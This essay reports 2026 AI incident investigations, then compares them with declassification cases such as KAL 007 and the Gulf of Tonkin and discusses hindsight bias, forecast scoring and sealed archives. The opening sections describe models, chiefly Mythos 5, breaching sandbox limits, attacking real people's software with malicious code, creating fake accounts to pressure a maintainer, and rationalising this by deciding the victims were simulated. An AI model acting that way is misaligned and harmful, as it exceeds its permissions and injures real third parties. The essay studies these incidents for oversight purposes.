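Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see whether the behaviour was limited to a few transcripts. In 150 runs of a capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided the people were bots or actors. The program running the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence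 of how the models behave in ordinary use.

A second set covered ordinary software and data work that the model couldn't finish without probing the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in all the replications, but its chart shows a higher rate here for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 70 percent. The replays of real transcripts also included an exception, in which Opus 5 held back less often than the research model had at the point where that model acted against its neighbours.

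The search through Mythos 5's training found no single root cause. It did find milder biased reasoning in 2 to 3 percent of training episodes, most often an argument that the tests wouldn't check some rule. The argument "this isn't real" accounted for only 0.5 percent of those cases. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards believing they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulations. This is plausible, but it would apply to the newer models too.

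Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to release the version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks that teach a model to accept failure, and admits that this probably contributed to the incidents. The company had worried that those tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the version trained without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the variation Anthropic was used to seeing. An investigator could not have discovered this from the weights alone, and would have needed a record of the choice and the alternative.

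### Who has checked Anthropic's work?

Anthropic was investigating its own models. It chose which moments to replay, had a Claude model simulate the missing tool replies, and relied on AI graders whose output it could only partly check. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The harsher verdict is more credible because it goes against the company's interest, but the conclusions that favour the company, such as its belief that current training methods can probably fix these faults, deserve more scrutiny.

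A second account can also introduce new errors. In its September assessment, Anthropic first wrote that the malicious package had stayed online for about 90 minutes and that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The next day it corrected these to less than an hour and one system. The July report had been right on both points.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gave it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who could share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

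The terms have varied in METR's other recent work on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication, although the company removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

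Anthropic promised in July to release the Mythos 5 transcript within a week, but did not release it until 9 September. Outsiders can use it to check how the company classified the model's reasoning. Repeating the replays would be harder because the cyber classifiers for three of Anthropic's newer models all blocked the exercise within the first 7,000 tokens. An outside researcher would probably need special access.

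### The British incident

UK AISI did have such access, and its incident involved the same model. It had run one security challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

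UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October, after sharing findings as they worked. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, UK AISI replayed the run from just before the malicious submission and edited the condensed summary the model was working from. Each edit added a sign that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When UK AISI also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 31 percent.

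UK AISI's results bring Mythos 5 closer to misalignment in the narrow sense than Anthropic's September results did, because the model attacked in circumstances where it could state that the victim was real. It may still not have applied that knowledge while working. The momentum effect may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because Anthropic's decisive notice was in the latest tool output, while UK AISI's edits were in a summary that soon became less prominent as the model's own activity accumulated.

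The researchers also listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument in Mythos 5's reasoning, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. A model that was merely bad at weighing evidence should also have made some errors that suggested the maintainer was real.

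OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic's choice of training tasks for Mythos 5 can't explain that. UK AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. It also advises testers to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 said the same about real people.

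## What does delayed declassification teach about judging old assessments?

Anthropic changed its account of its 2026 incidents within six weeks because it still had the transcripts and chose to reread them. Governments have often taken decades to release the evidence that would correct an official account. Four such cases can help anyone who later has to judge the safety assessments that AI companies are writing now. In each, later investigators could ask both whether the first assessment was wrong and whether the people who made it could have done better with what they knew.

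### The flight recorders that Moscow kept

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. US officials called the shootdown a deliberate attack on an airliner. Soviet leaders accused American intelligence of using the airliner as a spy plane, and the chief of their General Staff told reporters that this was "irrefutably proven".

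The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, had to investigate without the flight recorders, which store the cockpit conversation and the aircraft's movements. Its December 1983 report considered several ways the crew could have gone off course by accident, such as flying almost the whole way on a fixed compass heading without noticing. According to a critics' letter in The New York Review of Books, ICAO noted serious flaws in every scenario. ICAO's own panel of experts said it couldn't establish the exact cause.

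Soviet divers recovered both recorders within about two months of the crash, but Moscow kept them secret. Martynov's *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992), a top-secret review of the Russian foreign ministry's files, describes how diplomats answered most later requests by saying they had no additional information. The review never mentions the recorders. A historian who had only that ministry's files could easily have believed the diplomats, and some of the diplomats may have believed their own answer.

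Russia released the evidence in stages. In October 1992 President Yeltsin gave American and Korean delegations 12 documents, including cockpit transcripts, according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U. S*. Korean officials complained that they had received only the final minutes of radio traffic, not the recorder, according to The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data*. That December ICAO decided to complete its 1983 investigation, and in January 1993 Russia handed over the tapes. Investigators read them in France, compared them with American and Japanese air traffic recordings, and met three of the divers.

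The tapes supported the explanation that ICAO had listed first in 1983. The aircraft had held one magnetic heading from soon after take-off until the attack, so steadily that only the autopilot could have been flying it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*, the autopilot would follow the programmed route only if the aircraft was within 7.5 miles of it, and otherwise kept to its old heading. The crew had either never switched it over or switched it too late. ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* (1993) reports no evidence that they knew they were off course.

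Russia also released recordings of the Soviet commanders, which contradicted parts of both governments' accounts. The commanders had assumed the aircraft was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane, so they hadn't knowingly attacked an airliner. But nobody had called the crew on the distress frequency, although Moscow had claimed that it repeatedly tried to contact them. The US government may have known early on that the Soviets had misidentified the plane. Ruaviation (2015) describes Japanese diplomatic papers, opened after more than 30 years, in which a senior US official privately tells Japan about the mistake two months after the crash.

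ICAO's *Resolution Adopted by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1993) declared the inquiry complete and made the report public. The 1983 investigators did well to include the right explanation without claiming to have proved it, so their successors could finish the work once the missing evidence became available.

The tapes didn't persuade everyone. An unsigned text reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, apparently written by a Soviet or Russian commission, argues from the same recordings that the crew probably chose their route, partly because the pilots reported positions that didn't match their navigation instruments. The commission admitted it couldn't determine why they would have done this. ICAO's explanation is much more plausible, but the recordings are stronger evidence of what the autopilot did than of what the pilots were thinking.

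### Tissue from Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. US intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies.

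In 1993 Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues published their findings from 42 of the victims. The worst damage was consistently in the lymph nodes of the chest, as expected if the victims had inhaled the spores. Only nine had inflamed lymph nodes around the intestines, where infected meat would have been more likely to cause damage. A year later Meselson and colleagues published a map of where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory, the direction the wind had blown on 2 April, and livestock had died farther south along the same line.

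Researchers have since learned more from the same tissue. In 1998 Jackson and colleagues examined samples from 11 victims using a method for copying DNA that did not exist in 1979, and found several strains of the bacterium, which would be unusual in a natural outbreak. In 2016 Sahl and colleagues sequenced the bacterium's genome from two victims' samples and found no sign that anyone had engineered it to resist drugs. Even an honest written report from 1979 could not have answered a question about genetic engineering. This is a strong historical argument for keeping model weights and full transcripts, not only the conclusions drawn from them.

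Even so, the tissue established only how the victims became infected. Locating the source required a map, weather records and interviews with survivors. The cause of the release is less certain. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and failed to replace it, but he wasn't there, and the military has not opened its files. An AI company could likewise keep a model intact but lose the record of who connected it to the internet.

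### What the Tonkin summaries left out

North Vietnamese boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August 1964. Two days later the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes, and on 7 August Congress gave him authority to use force in Southeast Asia.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, had warned within hours that freak weather and overeager sonar operators could account for many of the reports. He suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. The historian Edwin Moïse concluded in a 1996 book that the second attack never happened.

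The National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted North Vietnamese messages that seemed to confirm the reported attack of 4 August 1964. Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, examined them in a history published in a classified journal in 2001. The NSA released it in 2005, 41 years after the events. Hanyok found that nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts had never reached the officials who needed them. One message that analysts had presented as preparation for an attack was probably about salvaging boats damaged on 2 August. Together, the omitted messages indicated that the North Vietnamese navy hadn't attacked that night.

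Hanyok believed that analysts had made an early mistake and then deliberately selected evidence to cover it up, although not on orders from politicians. Moïse thought the error was honest. Their disagreement is hard to settle now because the original Vietnamese text of the most important message is missing, so nobody can compare it with the translation. An AI investigator who has only a summary of a transcript faces a similar problem, and a model-written summary that repeats the agent's excuses as fact could be wrong in much the same way.

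The history was released slowly. Shane reported in the New York Times in October 2005 that NSA historians had been asking for its publication since 2002, and that some officials feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq.

### An estimate that inspectors could check

Those comparisons concerned the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported on the failure in 2004. In 2005 a presidential commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, called the agencies "dead wrong" on almost all of their pre-war judgements.

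The two inquiries could trace particular errors because the agencies had kept the sources and drafts. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories depended on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. Almost no American official had met him, and doubts about him did not reach many of the people relying on his reports. The error about aluminium tubes came from analysis rather than from a source. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for enriching uranium, while experts at the Energy Department correctly thought they were for ordinary rockets.

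The estimate recorded the Energy Department's objection, and the State Department's intelligence bureau set out a longer dissent on the nuclear programme, so later readers could see that some analysts had reached a better answer on the same evidence. The public couldn't see this at the time. The Senate committee found that an unclassified paper issued the same month had left out many of the doubts and disagreements in the secret version.

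### When governments have to open their files

All four of these releases depended on more than a scheduled date. Yeltsin chose to release the recorders, two pathologists saved the tissue, historians pressed the NSA, and a war exposed the error about Iraq. Fixed schedules should make disclosure depend less on luck.

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 (2009) by default declassifies records of permanent historical value at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Agencies can exempt information in nine categories, including details that would identify a human source, help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or harm current code-breaking. Most exemptions end after 50 years, but those for human sources and key weapon designs can last 75 years, or longer with special approval.

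Britain's 20-year rule requires government departments to transfer records selected for permanent preservation to the National Archives by the time the records are 20 years old. Until 2013 the limit was 30 years, and the government phased in the change over about a decade. Departments can hold records back on grounds such as national security if a minister approves, and the intelligence agencies keep most of theirs.

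Under these rules, an American record from 2026 would normally open at the end of 2051 and a British one around the end of 2046. The main advantage of a schedule is that officials have to justify continued secrecy, rather than historians having to justify release. But a schedule helps only if the record was kept, and the US National Archives estimates that just 1 to 3 percent of the federal government's records are worth keeping permanently. An early decision about what to throw away may therefore matter more than the release date.

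### Wrong, or unreasonable at the time?

An assessment can be wrong without being careless, or right by luck. If a doctor tells a patient that an operation has a 2 percent risk of death and the patient dies, the estimate may still have been accurate. Judging the people who made an assessment therefore requires reconstructing what they knew at the time, which is difficult for anyone who has learned what happened next.

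Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, people read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who weren't told the result gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance. Others, who read the same account with one added sentence saying that the British had won, gave it about 57 percent. People told that a different outcome had happened gave that outcome a higher probability than the uninformed group did.

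In further experiments Fischhoff asked people to ignore the result, or to estimate what readers who didn't know it would have said. Their estimates of how likely the result was were still too high. They didn't realise how much knowing the result had affected them, so a later investigator can't correct for hindsight just by trying to be fair.

Hindsight also changes which evidence seems important. Readers of Fischhoff's account gave more weight to details that fitted the outcome they had been told. After an AI incident, one sentence raising a concern in a 300-page evaluation may look like an obvious warning, even if it was one of perhaps 50 such sentences and the rest described problems that never occurred. An investigator should ask to see the other 49 as well.

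In the Iraq case, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2006) argued that the inquiries had partly made this mistake. He agreed that the analysts made serious errors, such as treating the absence of evidence as proof of Iraqi deception. But he thought better analysis of the information then available would probably have led to the same conclusion with less confidence, because Iraq had hidden weapons before and was behaving as if it still had some. If he is right, the agencies' main fault was overconfidence, and the remedy would be to state their uncertainty, which is easier than reaching the correct conclusion.

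The answer can also depend on whose knowledge the investigator considers. In August 1964 the NSA had enough intercepts to doubt the second attack, so its reports were unreasonable given what the agency knew. A White House official who read only those reports had a better excuse, though Herrick's warning should have prompted questions. The same distinction will matter when an AI company's board approves a model after reading a two-page summary of its tests.

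### Scoring old forecasts

If the original assessment includes probabilities, later readers can score it without relying on anyone's memory. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability and square the result. The score is the average over all forecasts:

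Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose three reviewers estimate, for each of ten new models, the chance that it will cause a serious incident within a year, and two of the models do.

| Reviewer | Estimate for the two models that caused incidents | Estimate for the other eight | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
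| A | 10% | 10% | (2 × 0.81 + 8 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.17 |
| B | 20% | 20% | (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.16 |
| C | 60% | 5% | (2 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.0025) ÷ 10 = 0.034 |

Reviewer B estimated the overall rate perfectly but couldn't tell the models apart, and scored only slightly better than A. With ten forecasts, that difference means very little. Reviewer C did much better by identifying the two dangerous models.

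A single forecast is even weaker evidence of a reviewer's judgement. A reviewer who gives an incident a 5 percent chance scores about 0.90 if it happens, which looks terrible. But a reviewer whose 5 percent forecasts are exactly right will still get that score on one in 20 of them, on average. An investigator can't tell from one such score whether the reviewer judged badly or was unlucky, so they would want to see the reviewer's other forecasts.

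*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian government intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their judgements, and they were good at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, as events they called likely happened more often than the probabilities they gave. Underconfidence was greater for harder questions and for those that mattered more to policy.

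This result helps correct the impression left by famous failures such as Iraq, which people remember because they were failures. Applying it to AI safety would be risky, though. Mandel and Barnes studied questions with clear answers, often about whether a foreign government would do something within months. A claim that a model isn't secretly misaligned may have no clear answer for years, and companies have made too few such claims to measure their accuracy statistically.

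Estimates given in words are much harder to score than numerical ones. In 1951 US analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible, later asked them what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent, although they had all agreed on the wording. If the attack had come, the analysts at both ends of that range could have claimed to be right.

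### What Anthropic wrote in August 2026

AI companies' risk reports have the same problem. Anthropic published a report on the dangers of its models in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also revised an earlier rating for some chemical and biological risks after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed before. The earlier rating had relied on a protection that was partly missing. Whether that rating was also unreasonable depends on how easily someone could have discovered the gap, which can't be determined from the rating alone.

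*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the section on AI's contribution to Anthropic's own research, both of which METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

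The public sentence wasn't false, but it left out the doubt, much as the unclassified paper on Iraq had done. A later reader would judge the two versions very differently. Anthropic could have used the same public wording whether it put the chance that the figure was below two at 60 percent or 95 percent. If the figure turned out to be above two, the 60 percent forecast would have a Brier score of 0.36 and the 95 percent forecast 0.90, where lower is better.

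In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's separate estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, was for October rather than July, and it measured progress on well-specified tasks, which isn't quite what Anthropic had described in August. Using that estimate to condemn the August report would be hindsight, but the private draft is fair evidence because it shows what the company believed when it wrote the public one.

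Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and its team wasn't unanimous. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

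METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so an investigator in 2036 will at least know what to ask for. Historians had no such list for flight 007, and a foreign ministry could deny having more information without contradicting any public document.

### What to write down at the time

METR (2026) also followed good practice in reviewing the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It kept both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original to readers because that version assessed the report as METR had first received it. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, a criticism that will stand even if the conclusion proves correct.

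METR (2026) also published its opinion of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although a more thorough assessment had already superseded it. METR dated the judgement to 23 September and explained that it was based on API access and some information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that their review of the August report's misalignment section relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Later readers of either review can therefore tell how much its reviewers had seen.

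Records of internal disagreement need the same care. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with a review by the company's own stress-testing team. If Anthropic keeps that review unedited, later readers can check whether anyone inside the company had raised the right objection.

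| What to record | What a later reader could work out |
|---|---|
| A probability for each main claim, with a date by which to check it | Whether the assessors were well calibrated across many claims |
| The evidence they had, and what they asked for but didn't get | Whether a better conclusion was possible at the time |
| Dissent, in the dissenter's own words | Whether someone saw the problem and why others disagreed |
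| The private and public versions | Whether doubts disappeared before publication |
| What the company decided, and which alternatives it rejected | Whether the assessment affected anything |

The assessors should also write down what would change their minds. A statement such as "We would raise this rating if a model concealed its actions in more than 1 percent of tests" is easy to check years later. It also protects the assessors from critics who invent a stricter test after the fact.

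People who expect their forecasts to be scored may avoid bold ones or make them too vague to check. A company's lawyers will also dislike a written record that its own staff put the chance of serious harm at 15 percent. The underconfidence that Mandel and Barnes found on important questions may reflect a similar caution. Scoring teams over many forecasts, instead of punishing individuals for one, should reduce the problem but won't remove it.

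### Where the comparison with governments fails

AI investigators have a great advantage over historians because they can rerun a saved model. They can test it with new questions in 2040, and its answers will not have been affected by the passage of time, legal advice or news coverage, as a human witness's might be.

Investigators could try to reduce hindsight bias by questioning a model trained before the incident, which can't know how it turned out. For example, they could give a checkpoint from mid-2026 the evidence that a safety team had in August 2026, and ask it how likely various outcomes are. Its answers wouldn't prove what a reasonable person would have thought, and they might favour the company that trained it. The investigators would also have to remove any hints of the result from the evidence. But they could repeat the question thousands of times and compare answers from several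 companies' old models.

The advantage applies only to the model's behaviour. People decided to connect a test to the internet, release one version instead of another or call a risk "low", and a checkpoint doesn't record how they made those decisions. To investigate them, AI investigators depend on ordinary documents and witnesses, as ICAO did when it met the divers. They should interview people early, since staff in this industry change employers often.

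Governments also usually still exist when their secrets can be released. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's recorders and could hand them over, but a failed AI company may have no successor with any interest in its files. In most countries no law requires a private company to keep historical records, let alone to open them after 25 years. Company records that do become public generally do so through litigation or regulators. In 1998 legal settlements with American states forced tobacco companies to publish millions of internal documents, which researchers still use. After the energy company Enron collapsed, a federal regulator investigating it released hundreds of thousands of its employees' emails in 2003. In both cases, the documents became public only after enormous harm had led to lawsuits or the company's collapse.

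A single release date for all AI records would also be too late for some and too early for others. Twenty-five years is reasonable for a diplomatic cable but too long for most commercial secrets, while a detailed method for making a pathogen could be as dangerous in 2051 as it is today.

### Sealed files with a release date

A company could instead deposit its unredacted assessments with a trusted archive that would open them on a set date. Timothy May, a founder of the pro-encryption cypherpunk movement, proposed "timed-release crypto" in 1993. In *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner described two ways to do it. Trusted agents could hold the key until the date, or the sender could lock the message with a puzzle that takes a computer a predictable number of years to solve. One of their examples was a diary that its owner wants kept unreadable for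 50 years.

A time-lock puzzle is a poor choice for safety records. In 1999 Rivest set one that was meant to take about 35 years, but Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. A puzzle would also release a dangerous recipe on schedule along with everything else, whereas human trustees can withhold a few pages and open the rest.

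No AI company or legislature appears to have adopted a sealed deposit of safety assessments with a fixed opening date, and the closest proposals concern other material or a different timetable. Mowshowitz, who also wants outsiders to take custody of old model weights, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Congress should want to see METR's full report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be quicker than a sealed deposit and may be the better tool if the redacted evidence bears on a present danger, but it would probably lead to years of argument about each document.

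A workable version might have three tiers. Ordinary assessments, with their probabilities and dissents, could open after five years. Technical details that would help a competitor could open after ten. Instructions that could help someone build a weapon would stay closed until an independent panel judged them safe to release, and the panel would have to publish its reasons each time it refused. The company would publish a digital fingerprint of the whole file on the day of the deposit, so that nobody could improve a forecast later without being detected. If the company dissolved, the archive would keep the file and the release dates would still apply.

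The archive would also need the power to refuse a company that wanted its file back. A voluntary agreement might fail the first time a deposit turned out to be embarrassing. A condition attached to government contracts or to access to public computing facilities would be harder to escape.

Courts can also force an archive to release sealed records early. From 2001 Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who understood that the tapes would stay sealed until they died. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting on a British request, subpoenaed some of the tapes for a murder investigation, and after a long legal fight the college had to hand over several interviews. Many participants felt betrayed, and some asked for their recordings back. An AI archive that promised engineers complete secrecy could lose their trust in the same way. Legislators could bar the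 use of engineers' opinions in civil suits, as American aviation law does for official findings on the cause of a crash, while still letting prosecutors obtain evidence of a crime. Without such a law, the archive should warn engineers, before they write anything, that a court may read their accounts before the planned release date.
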